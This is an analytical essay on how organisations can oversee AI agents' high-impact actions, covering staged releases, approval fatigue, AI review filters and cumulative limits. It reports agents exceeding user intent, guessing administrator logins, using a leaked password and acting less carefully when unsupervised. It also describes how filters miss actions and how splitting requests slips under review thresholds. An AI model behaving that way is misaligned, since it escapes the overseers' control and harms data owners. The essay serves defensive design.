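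Staging a security fix limits the damage if the fix is faulty, but it leaves the waiting machines open to attack. Suppose attackers break into 100 of a million unprotected machines each hour, and a fix has a 1% chance of crashing every machine it reaches. Releasing it to all the machines at once causes 10,000 crashes on average, while the three-stage release causes 280. If each of the two waits lasts five hours, the delay allows about 945 more break-ins. Staging is then worthwhile unless a break-in is more than about ten times as bad as a crash. If each wait lasts half an hour, that threshold rises to about a hundred times, provided that the crashes appear within the half hour.

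An urgent fix should therefore usually go through short stages instead of skipping them. Microsoft did something similar in 2018, when it had to protect millions of machines quickly from Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft set Gandalf to catch as many faults as possible, accepting more false alarms, and had engineers watch the release and investigate every alarm.

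### Who goes first

Staging lowers total harm by concentrating it on the first group. In the three-stage example, the first 1% of users receive every faulty change, the next 9% receive one in ten, and the remaining 90% receive one in a hundred. If the same people always go first, they receive a hundred times as many faulty changes as most other users.

Cloudflare's choice of free customers for the first group is partly defensible, since they pay nothing and also get improvements first. But most of them probably don't know about the arrangement, and a small charity's website may matter as much to its visitors as a bank's does. CrowdStrike's early adopters had at least volunteered. Microsoft has moved some of its own critical services to a separate Azure Front Door fleet that uses day-old configuration. This protects those services but means outside customers encounter a bad configuration first.

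A company could choose a new random group for each release, so everyone would face the same 2.8% chance of receiving a given faulty change. Random selection would often make the trial more informative too. The December fault at Cloudflare affected only customers who used both the older traffic software and a particular set of firewall rules, and a first group without any of them would not have revealed the fault. For changes that could cause serious harm, such as an update to medical devices, random selection isn't enough, and the operator should ask the first group for consent.

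## Can people give large approvals the attention they need?

Even a staged release usually needs someone to approve its start, and that person has a fixed number of hours. The earlier formula for review time assumed that a company could buy another hour of review whenever that hour was worth $100. If it can't, time spent on one request comes out of another, and checking every action equally leaves less attention for the few that matter most.

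### Four requests out of four hundred

Suppose one reviewer at the company with the misspelled streets receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day. Four of them change 100,000 addresses each, and the other 396 change ten each. As before, every request has a 1% chance of being wrong, a wrong address costs $20, and each hour of review halves the chance of missing a flaw.

| How the reviewer spends the day | Time per large request | Expected loss |
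|---|---|---|
| Equal time for all 400 requests | 72 seconds | $79,700 |
| Only on the four large requests | 2 hours | $20,800 |
| Only on four small requests, by mistake | none | $80,800 |

Without any review the expected loss would also be about $80,800, so giving every request 72 seconds reduces it by only $1,100. Giving the whole day to the four large requests reduces it by $60,000. Flaws may be easier to see in a small request, but even if one minute of review halved the chance of missing them, the reviewer should ignore the small requests until each large one has had more than seven hours. The one exception is that the reviewer should look quickly at a few small requests chosen at random, in case all the small requests share an error.

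Picking the wrong four requests loses little in this example, because 72 seconds of review was nearly worthless. Ranking requests by leverage works better than giving each one equal time, as long as the ranking finds the right four on more than about one day in fifty. If a glance were enough to catch most disasters, the ranking would have to be much more reliable.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve nearly all of its permission requests. The rate was 93% according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, just as most changes that reach an advisory board are sound, so neither figure proves that users were careless.

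In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. If people tire in the same way in the 400-request example, the small requests take up time and also cut the chance of catching a flaw in a large request late in the day by more than two-thirds.

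The testers were working on a practice project where mistakes would not harm them, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own systems. Those who completed 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had a reason to want manual approval to look bad. Still, even if the true rate of catching dangerous commands were three times as high, people would have approved more than half of them.

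Many users avoid approval requests by granting a standing permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the sessions of people who had signed up for Claude Code since September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request. Many of these rules covered every Python script, for example, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A company that insists on approval for every small action may therefore end up with one approval that triggers an enormous number of effects.

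Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, which Claude sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more help. Stepping in would also have come too late to save most of the 48,000 files that Claude Code allegedly deleted.

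The same work gives a rough idea of how many actions need careful attention. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 random tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to run their own agents, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. If the reviewer's 400 requests were like these calls, about three would be irreversible, few enough to examine properly. The true share among approval requests is probably higher, because many tool calls only read information and need no approval. Claude also judged each call in isolation, so it could not recognise a series of harmless steps that add up to something large. Irreversible actions can also have a small fan-out, as in the example given, an email to a customer, which has a fan-out of one.

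Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The pattern suggests that people supervise most closely where supervision is easy, although complex tasks are not always the ones with the most at stake.

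People seem to look harder at some larger approvals. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which can each cover dozens of steps, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users presumably just preferred another approach, and rejecting a plan before work begins wastes little effort. Even so, the difference is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace many small requests with a few large ones.

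### Do people review larger changes less carefully?

A plan is usually short enough to read, but a change to forty files may not be. *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (Witter dos Santos and Nunes, 2018) analysed 8,329 reviews at a company that makes software for network equipment. For larger changes, a smaller share of the invited reviewers took part, and they left fewer comments per hundred lines. Reviews of changes of 601–800 lines took only twice as long as reviews of changes a tenth of that size. Those times include days when nobody was reading, but they suggest that each line of a large change got less attention.

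Other studies found that larger changes receive more comments and go through more rounds of revision, which seems to conflict with this. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) summarises both sides and also cites a finding that review is more effective on smaller changes. All of these findings can be true if a change with ten times as many lines gets, say, three times as many comments. An older study that CMCrossroads describes found that reviewers discovered far fewer defects per line once they looked at more than 200 lines at a time. But large changes may contain fewer defects per line to begin with, for instance if much of the code is repetitive.

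*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 changes to 182 open-source projects. Each extra file in a change lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files lowered them by about 60%. The paper also cites an experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug if it was in the first file listed than if it was in the last.

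The evidence that this thinner attention lets more bugs through is weaker. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as buggy if someone later changed it to fix a bug. By that measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth were buggy, a small difference. Changes to about ten files did best, and very small and very large ones did worse. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix, perhaps because reviewers comment most on difficult code. The measure is also crude, since it classes more than half of all files as buggy.

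These studies measure how much a reviewer has to read, which is different from fan-out. The script that corrects a million addresses may be twenty lines long, and the new refund limit is a single number. Reviewers can give such changes their full attention if they know what depends on them. Too little attention is a bigger problem for long plans and for batches in which every item is different. Splitting those requests into readable parts should help.

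### When the number of changes doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Average output per developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of changes, so the load on each reviewer also doubled.

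The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month both before and after the increase. Reviewers handled the extra work almost entirely by approving changes without comment, and the number of these approvals roughly doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled part of the gap, and their coverage rose from 19% of changes to 84%. This is direct evidence for the argument from scarcity, because reviewers gave hardly any more careful attention when the demand for it doubled.

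The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so the lost comments may not have been preventing much in routine changes. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. A larger total number of changes also dilutes the share. The study doesn't show whether reviewers saved their comments for the changes with the most at stake, which matters more here than the average.

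*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in public code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes that used AI, and 46% as many on other changes.

### Signing off in batches

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna did this for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. An algorithm called PXDX checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that test or treatment. Cigna's doctors then signed the rejections in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty took about ten seconds. According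 to internal documents, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said nobody lost care, because the reviews happen after treatment. It declined to answer further questions about the process. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members have sued the company in California, arguing that state rules require a proper review of each claim.

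The 300,000 signatures took about 100 hours in total. Spending even one minute on each file would have taken 5,000 hours, the work of about fifteen full-time doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would be inefficient and require hiring many more doctors. That is a reasonable objection to a long review of every claim, but if one rejection in ten of a $350 test were wrong, the expected loss of $35 per rejection would equal the cost of about ten minutes of a doctor's time at $200 an hour. The patient bears that loss, so the insurer has little financial reason to prevent it.

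The decisions that triggered the most rejections were about what to put on the list. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage. It estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra rejections a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. If doctors had spent forty hours examining that decision, they would have spent eight seconds for each extra rejection expected in the first year, nearly seven times as long as they spent on each signature.

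A good list would still be wrong for some patients. In one case Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test because the patient had no documented deficiency, though only a test could have shown one. An outside doctor overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few such mistakes are discovered, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. A company that approves an agent's decisions in batches should therefore check a random sample itself instead of waiting for complaints.

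### How many agents can one person supervise?

In robotics, "fan-out" means the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it in 2003 as a measure of how far robots extend human attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave a simple formula for it the following year:

robots per person = activity time / interaction time

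Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after an instruction. Interaction time is how long the person needs to choose a robot, understand its situation, plan the next instruction, and give it. If a robot works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can keep five such robots busy.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula with people who each had eighteen simulated robots available to race through mazes. When the robots stopped at the first obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 moving. When the robots could plan a short way ahead, the average was 5.1, or 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, so they calculated it from the formula and checked that it was similar for all types of robot, as it should be with identical controls. This mostly worked, except when people could barely keep one robot moving.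 Interaction time also seemed to grow with the number of robots, because people had more to monitor and switched between robots more often.

The formula applies only partly to AI agents, because it measures how many robots stay busy rather than how many mistakes are caught, and the simulated robots never crashed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's median turn in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds, but one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone who answers each agent in 15 seconds could keep three agents busy if their turns lasted 45 seconds and 180 if they lasted 45 minutes, but nobody can check 45 minutes of work in 15 seconds. A company that tried to maximise this kind of fan-out would push its reviewers towards the speed of Cigna's doctors.

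Olsen and Goodrich also discuss how to choose which robot gets attention next. They compare taking turns to a security guard who watches each camera for an equal time and will probably miss a fast intruder. Showing the guard the camera with the most movement works better, except in a windstorm, when the guard would see waving trees. They conclude that a bad ranking can be worse than taking turns. Ranking approvals by number of effects alone would have the same weakness, as with the newsletter and the research archive.

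### Filtering requests before a person sees them

Some companies now use a second AI model to decide which of an agent's actions to stop. In Cursor, the programming tool in the PocketOS case, a small model reviews any action that is neither on a list of permitted commands nor confined to an isolated environment. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this model can open files before it decides, because whether a command that runs a script is safe depends on the script. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can often find a safer way without asking the user.

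Cursor's model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, though that figure may cover different kinds of action. Cursor tested the model on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases. Gomes and McPeak give no figure for the dangerous actions it missed, so the low interruption rate doesn't show that the model is safe.

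Anthropic has published error rates for the filter in Claude Code's "auto mode". A fast first stage decides yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first one flagged. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so they would stop only one or two of the reviewer's 396 small requests if those were harmless. They also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

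In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic describes this error as a failure to check whether the user's consent covers everything the action could affect. Inside Anthropic, the filter has also blocked Claude from killing processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and from deleting running training jobs that were using hundreds of processors.

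A reviewer model may share the agent's errors, in which case its approval adds little, as with the panels of AI judges. Anthropic's filter is a Claude model, like the agent it reviews. To reduce the risk, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results, so the filter sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. This keeps the agent from talking the filter into a bad decision, and it improved the results in Anthropic's tests. But it doesn't remove misunderstandings that both models learned in training, and it hides useful facts, such as whether the agent found a job number in a real search or made it up. Anthropic has since given the filter some independent evidence, including whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination.

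In the experiment with paid testers, the filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. But that result is weak evidence about shared errors, because the researchers had planted the commands. The 52 real actions are a better test, since Claude chose them. But Anthropic could include only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so the sample would not include a mistake that the agent, the filter and every person involved failed to notice.

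Having a tired person check what the filter let through would hardly have helped. The testers refused only six of the 116 planted commands that the filter missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% of the planted commands, compared with 89% for the filter alone. A person who sees five requests a day instead of 400 might do much better, but the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

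A filter of this kind also won't reliably send the largest requests to that person, because it checks mainly for actions that are dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. If a clerk asks for a million address corrections and the agent writes a faulty script, the filter would probably let the script run because the task looks routine and the clerk requested it. The company would need a separate rule that sends large batches to a reviewer.

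## Can the reach of an action be known before it is taken?

A reviewer with 400 requests can spend the day on the four largest only if someone knows which four those are. The formula for review hours also depends on knowing the number of records. Someone has to work out that number before the agent acts, which is much easier for some kinds of action than for others.

| Kind of action | Example | How to estimate its reach beforehand |
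|---|---|---|
| Explicit batch | Delete these 14,000 messages | Count the list |
| Command that selects its own targets | Correct every record with this spelling | Run the selection without the change |
| Configuration change | Edit an entry in a network directory | Follow a map of what depends on it |
| Standing rule | Pay every refund below $200 | Extrapolate from past cases |

### Counting without acting

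The count for an explicit batch is exact if the approval covers the list itself. If the owner instead approves "all promotional messages older than a year" and the agent repeats the search an hour later, the number of matching messages may have changed.

The usual method for a command that selects its own targets is a *dry run*, which carries out the selection but not the change. The database can report how many records contain the misspelled street before the script alters any of them. The agent can also run the whole command inside a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database can cancel together, and check what changed before cancelling it. This can also reveal changes in linked tables, but it isn't safe in every database. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) point out in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that database programs differ in whether a transaction covers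 changes to the structure of the data, such as dropping a table. Where it doesn't, cancelling the transaction would not restore the dropped table.

Kaya and colleagues gave six small AI models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database programs. In one task, they named the five tables an application used and told the agent to remove anything else, but their list left out a backup copy of the orders. In 215 of the 392 trials that ended in permanent loss, the agent destroyed only that backup, either in this task or in one about freeing disk space. A list of what to keep doesn't show what the agent will delete, but a dry run would have named the backup.

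A dry run also has to use the same connection as the real command. On Valkey, one of the nine programs, every connection starts in database number 0, where the researchers had put the live data. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with losses, the agent sent a command to empty the test data and emptied the live data instead. A dry run that counted records through the agent's own connection would have counted the live ones, while a separate count of the test database would have been accurate but wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

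Tools that manage cloud infrastructure offer a similar preview. Terraform, for example, compares the setup an engineer wants with a file that records what already exists, then lists what it would create, change and destroy. The preview is accurate only if that file is. Kaya and colleagues describe an agent at DataTalks.Club that ran Terraform's destroy command against an out-of-date file in February 2026 and deleted the live database along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal copy. A preview would have helped only if it had listed that database and the reader had recognised it as the live one.

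Commands that run other programs are harder to preview, because their effects depend on code that the command doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another project with different build instructions, the same command deletes the source code and its history.

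The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there, and records which files it changed, which passwords or keys it read and which network connections it tried to make. An AI approver then sees a summary of about four kilobytes. If there are too many events to list, the summary still gives the total, so a rule based on fan-out can use it. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result instead of running the command again, so the outcome can't differ from the trial run. If the approver rejects it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

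Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, most of which judge a command by its text. On 682 tasks from an existing test, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the others. On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool the agent had to run, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the others. Each of those 102 tasks had a harmless twin with the same command, and Caper blocked only 1% of the twins. Approvers that read only the text tended to block both versions or neither. Observing the effects reduced both harm and false alarms, while having a model predict them reduced only harm.

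The method works only for effects that stay inside the workspace, since restoring a snapshot can't recall an email. Caper therefore blocks outside network access and records any attempt to use it. This shows the approver that a script tries to send mail, but not necessarily how much. A script that stops at its first failed connection would show one attempt, even if it would otherwise have emailed a million customers.

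### Maps of dependencies

A configuration change edits one setting and affects the system through every component that reads it. Engineers trace these effects with a *dependency graph*, which has an arrow from each component to those that rely on it. If the graph is complete, following the arrows from the setting as far as they go shows every component the change could affect.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose such a map for a bank's AI agents. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent fails a test and the system blocks the six that use its output, directly or through other agents, while the remaining ten keep working. They prove that the system always blocks exactly the agents that can be reached by following the arrows from the failed one. This result follows almost immediately from their blocking rule, and it offers no protection if an arrow is missing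 from the map.

Following every arrow usually overestimates an action's reach, because most changes don't spread that far. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* follows only a few arrows. It labels an action low, medium or high risk by comparing its blast radius with those of 50 past incidents, with cut-offs a third and two thirds of the way up. These labels are relative, so a company whose past incidents were all severe could label a serious action "low".

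Dependencies missing from the map are more dangerous, because they make a large change look small. At Cloudflare, a change to database permissions stopped much of the network because it affected a query that few people would have thought to put on a map.

Programmers have measured how often such maps miss something. In *change impact analysis*, they predict which other parts of a program will need changing when one part changes. For example, if a function starts sorting its results differently, functions that relied on the old order need an update. *Evaluating Heuristics for Iterative Impact Analysis* (Wang, Petrenko and Rajlich, 2019) reports that earlier automatic methods found from about 12% to 79% of the affected parts, a measure called recall.

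Results with language models are no better so far. For *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) hand-labelled 1,931 changed pieces of code from 263 bug fixes in 22 projects. Their best system, in which three AI agents refined a dependency analysis, had an F1 score of 33.3%. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100% only if both are perfect. An earlier system had a recall of 36.3% and a precision of 28.2% on a smaller test. Stengg and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, so current models may do better. Results are also better for written requirements, which are shorter and more explicit than code. *DRILS* (2026) reports 87% recall and 76% precision.

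An analysis with this accuracy could still support a rule based on reach, because the rule depends more on how many parts a change affects than on which ones. Suppose a change affects 100 parts. An analysis with 36% recall and 28% precision would list about 129 parts, of which only 36 are right. The list is a poor guide to what the reviewer should check, but its length is close to the true count because the false entries roughly make up for the missing ones. Under the earlier assumptions, even a twofold error in the count changes the best review time by only an hour. However, average accuracy doesn't show how large the worst errors are. A change that appears to affect one component but actually affects ten thousand would get far too little review. The tests above provide little evidence about such changes, and Stengg and colleagues included only fixes to between one and five files.

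More thorough methods take more time. Wang and colleagues describe a tool that leads a programmer from each affected part to all its neighbours. In earlier tests, this approach could find every affected part if the programmer also inspected a lot of irrelevant code. They tried several ways of ranking the neighbours to save effort, but none did better than a random order. For *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 people in Sweden and India who worked on an automation system. The paper estimates that engineers spent 50–100 hours a year on impact analysis, roughly 3–6% of their working time. A company could justify that much work for a control system, but not for every setting an agent proposes to change.

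*Software World Models* (2026) describes an approach that uses fewer resources, in which a model predicts the outcome of a change many times. The estimated chance that a program will break is the share of predictions in which it does, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of broken programs. The agent can then run a real test on the program it would gain most from checking, and use the result to update the other estimates.

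The company should keep the imagined outcomes as well as their average. If 200 programs each have a 2% chance of breaking, the expected number of broken programs is four. But if they all read the same setting, that average can come from a 2% chance that all 200 break together. The same applies to records corrected by a single script.

### Rules for cases that don't exist yet

Nobody can count the effects of a standing rule in advance, because most of them depend on what other people do later. The shop that wants to raise its automatic refund limit from $20 to $200 can estimate them by applying the new limit to last year's claims. Suppose it finds 6,000 claims between the two amounts, of which staff refused 300. Under the new limit, the shop would have paid those 300 bad claims. Next year's number is likely to be higher, because customers who learn about the limit will make claims they wouldn't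 have made before.

The shop can avoid much of the guesswork by capping how many times a rule can be used instead of predicting its effects. If the new limit expires after 500 refunds, the reviewer knows before approving it that the shop can refund at most $100,000 under it. An "always allow" permission has no maximum fan-out unless it also expires, for example after fifty uses. The company then has to handle a renewal request every fifty uses, but it can look at the results of those uses before deciding.

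### Do agents notice when an action is large?

It would help if the agent recognised large actions by itself and asked for more review. AURA-Eval, the test by Shang and colleagues, gives some evidence on whether current models do this. It starts from 157 recorded agent sessions in which ordinary use, without an attacker, led to a risky situation. The test cuts each session off just before a critical decision and asks a model for its next thought and action.

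They then used AI models to rewrite the situation, changing one of six risk mechanisms at a time: how harmful the action itself is, its scale, how vulnerable the target is, how much else depends on it, whether anyone can check the action first, and whether anyone can undo it. To raise the scale, for example, a message to one person might become a message to every employee. The agent's earlier recorded steps stayed the same word for word, and a panel of three AI models rejected rewrites that changed anything else important. These rewrites, along with further variations that made the risk harder to spot, produced 1,249 test items, which the researchers gave to 20 models.

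In about half of the items, the agent could do what the user asked without causing harm. In the rest it couldn't, so the safe response was to refuse, ask or suggest something else. The strongest models acted unsafely in 5–7% of the items where the request could be carried out safely and in 27–40% of those where it couldn't. In this second group, general-purpose open models, most of them smaller, acted unsafely in 58–83% of items.

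When no safe way to comply existed, models acted unsafely in 57% of the cases that varied scale, against 38% of those that varied how harmful the action was. Only the cases that removed prior oversight had a higher rate, at 60%. Not every session could be rewritten in every way, so the first two percentages come from partly different situations, and some of the scale cases may have been harder from the start. The difference is therefore not enough to conclude that models overlook scale more than severity.

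A fairer measure is how often a model that had handled the original situation safely responded unsafely after the change. Across nine models, this happened in 14 of 78 cases (17.9%) when the scale increased and in 45 of 86 (52.3%) when oversight disappeared. For the four strongest of those models, the figures were 7 of 45 and 16 of 44. A larger scale therefore rarely made a safe response unsafe, and most of the unsafe responses in the 57% would probably have occurred at the smaller scale too.

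These samples are small. Only 84 of the 1,249 items varied scale, and each model contributed between 2 and 14 of the 78 cases. Even if the cases were independent, the true share could be from about 11% to 28%. A model may also change its answer when the same situation is run again. The AI judges that labelled the responses agreed with people 79% of the time on whether an action was safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

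Still, an agent that is no more reckless at a larger scale may not have noticed the scale. In 78% of the unsafe responses to scale cases, the model's written reasoning treated the risk as no concern. A company that relied on its agent to flag large actions would have missed most of these. The count of effects should come from the database or the tool, as in a dry run.

The oversight result may matter more for designing risk tiers. In one case, a user asked an agent to share a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers with a marketing agency. Eight of the nine models stopped, checked or asked. When the user approved the sharing in advance and said they would be unavailable, all nine sent the file. The user had also described the file as "standard marketing contact info", which may explain part of the change. But if agents are less careful when they believe nobody will check, moving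 small actions into a tier without review could raise the error rate in that tier.

### Counting effects or weighing them

Even a perfect count of deleted rows may be a poor guide to harm, because it doesn't show whether the data can be recovered. Kaya and colleagues found that the database programs differed less in what a mistake destroyed than in what people could recover. With default settings, the share of trials with permanent loss ranged from none of 432 on Apache Cassandra, which automatically saves a copy before it empties or drops a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. (The researchers had turned off and cleared a log that might have helped MySQL recover.) In a separate test without AI models, a basic backup restored every lost protected record on all four programs tested.

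The alternatives are to weight each effect by its severity and reversibility, or to use a broader score. The one that Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose is

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the worst harm the agent could do. Autonomy runs from 1, if a person approves every action, to 5, if nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for irreversible actions such as payments, up to a total of 20. The cap was introduced because a plain count of tools was misleading. Adding the number of tools to impact times autonomy would have given an agent with 60 read-only tools a score of 32, higher than the 29 for an agent that values collateral. With the cap and the weights, the read-only agent scores 9.2 and the collateral agent scores 15.8.

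The three methods can rank the same actions in three different orders. Suppose one agent wants to send a newsletter with a dead link to a million readers, another wants to correct 100,000 addresses, and a third wants to delete the only copy of a research archive worth $10 million. A reader's time is worth $20 an hour, a wrong address costs $20, and the company can repair 40% of the address damage but nothing else. For the score, the newsletter agent has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 4, the address agent 6 and 3, and the archive agent 10 and 1. Each agent has one tool for reading and one for taking its action.

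| Action | Plain count | Count weighted by severity and reversibility | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the newsletter | 1,000,000 | $28,000 | 7.0 |
| Correct the addresses | 100,000 | $1.2 million | 12.0 |
| Delete the archive | 1 | $10 million | 8.2 |

The plain count ranks the newsletter first and the archive last, and the weighted count reverses this order. The score ranks the addresses first, mainly because the archive agent asks for approval before every action and so is rated less autonomous.

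Using this score to set review is circular, because the score already counts approval as a safeguard. An agent that needs approval for everything can score at most 14, and the middle tier starts at 15.2, so the agent always lands in the lowest tier, even if it can delete the archive. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj designed the score to decide how thoroughly a bank should test an agent before using it, and including autonomy makes sense for that purpose. But the score has no term for the number of effects, and a reviewer can't use it to decide how closely to check one request.

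The weighted count is the best of the three for that task, but its weights are guesses. Nobody knows whether the archive is worth $10 million or $2 million. However, review time grows so slowly with the stakes that a fivefold error changes it by little more than two hours under the earlier assumptions. The more serious risk is that whoever wants the approval also chooses the weights. A company can reduce this risk by taking the count from the database and the severity from a short list of dollar values that it sets in advance for each kind of effect. It should also show the reviewer the count and the severity separately, because many small losses can be checked by sampling, while a single permanent loss needs review by someone who knows what the archive is for.

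### Splitting a large action into small ones

Any rule that gives larger actions more review also gives people a reason to make their actions look smaller. The clearest evidence comes from public contracts. Starting in July 2006, Czech officials could choose which firms to invite to bid, as long as they invited at least five and expected the contract to cost less than a threshold, which was 20 million koruna (about $1 million) for construction. Above the threshold, they had to let any firm compete. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studied the expected values of contracts under this rule.

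An earlier version, in Palguta (2016), *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules*, covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. After the reform, the number of contracts in the narrow band just below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The construction cluster stayed exactly at the threshold while prices rose, so a sudden need for projects of that size can't explain it. About 11% of the contracts that went through the lighter procedure seem to have been manipulated, and these were three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners.

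This shows that officials responded to the threshold quickly and in large numbers, but it doesn't prove that the public got worse value. Palguta had no data on the quality of the work, and he cites research in which lighter procedures sped up purchasing without measurable harm.

They probably did so mostly by lowering their estimates, because Czech law already required them to estimate the value of a whole project rather than each contract in it. The officials' own engineers made the estimates, the cost standards weren't binding, and firms could bid above the estimate. This is another reason to take the count for an AI agent's action from a source that neither the agent nor the person seeking approval can edit.

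An agent may get around a review threshold without intending to, because many interfaces accept only a thousand records at a time and the agent has to split a large job to fit. Some agents also look for another route when they are blocked. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the agents lacked the right to delete a table, and in 127 of 288 trials they tried to log in under guessed administrator names. The database refused every attempt. In 24 of 4,032 trials under restricted rights, agents used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table. Nobody had asked the agents to do either of these things, though the models were small and guessing passwords isn't the same as splitting a batch.

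If review time rises smoothly with the number of records, reporting 19,900 instead of 20,100 saves little review, which removes part of the temptation to do so. With the logarithmic formula, splitting a request at first increases the total review time. One request for a million corrections requires 10.4 hours of review, while two requests for half a million require 9.4 hours apiece, or almost 19 in total. A thousand requests of a thousand records would take about 470 hours. But the formula prescribes no review below about 720 records, so two thousand requests of 500 records would all go through unchecked. Most schemes have a tier without review, so they can also be avoided by splitting a request into small enough pieces.

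The standard reply is a *cumulative limit*. The system adds each new request to everything that has gone through in, say, the past 24 hours, and sends it to a reviewer if the total exceeds the limit. With a limit of 10,000 records, the first twenty requests of 500 go through and the twenty-first goes to a reviewer. The 24-hour window has to move forward continuously, because if the total resets at midnight, an agent can correct 10,000 records at 11.59 p.m. and another 10,000 two minutes later. Google's suggested budget of changes, which only a person can refill, is a cumulative limit without a time window. So are the fixed caps on deletions in some products, if they apply to a running total.

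When a request reaches the limit, the reviewer should see the whole accumulated batch. The twenty-first request looks just like the previous twenty, so a reviewer who saw only that one would have no more reason to stop it than to stop the first.

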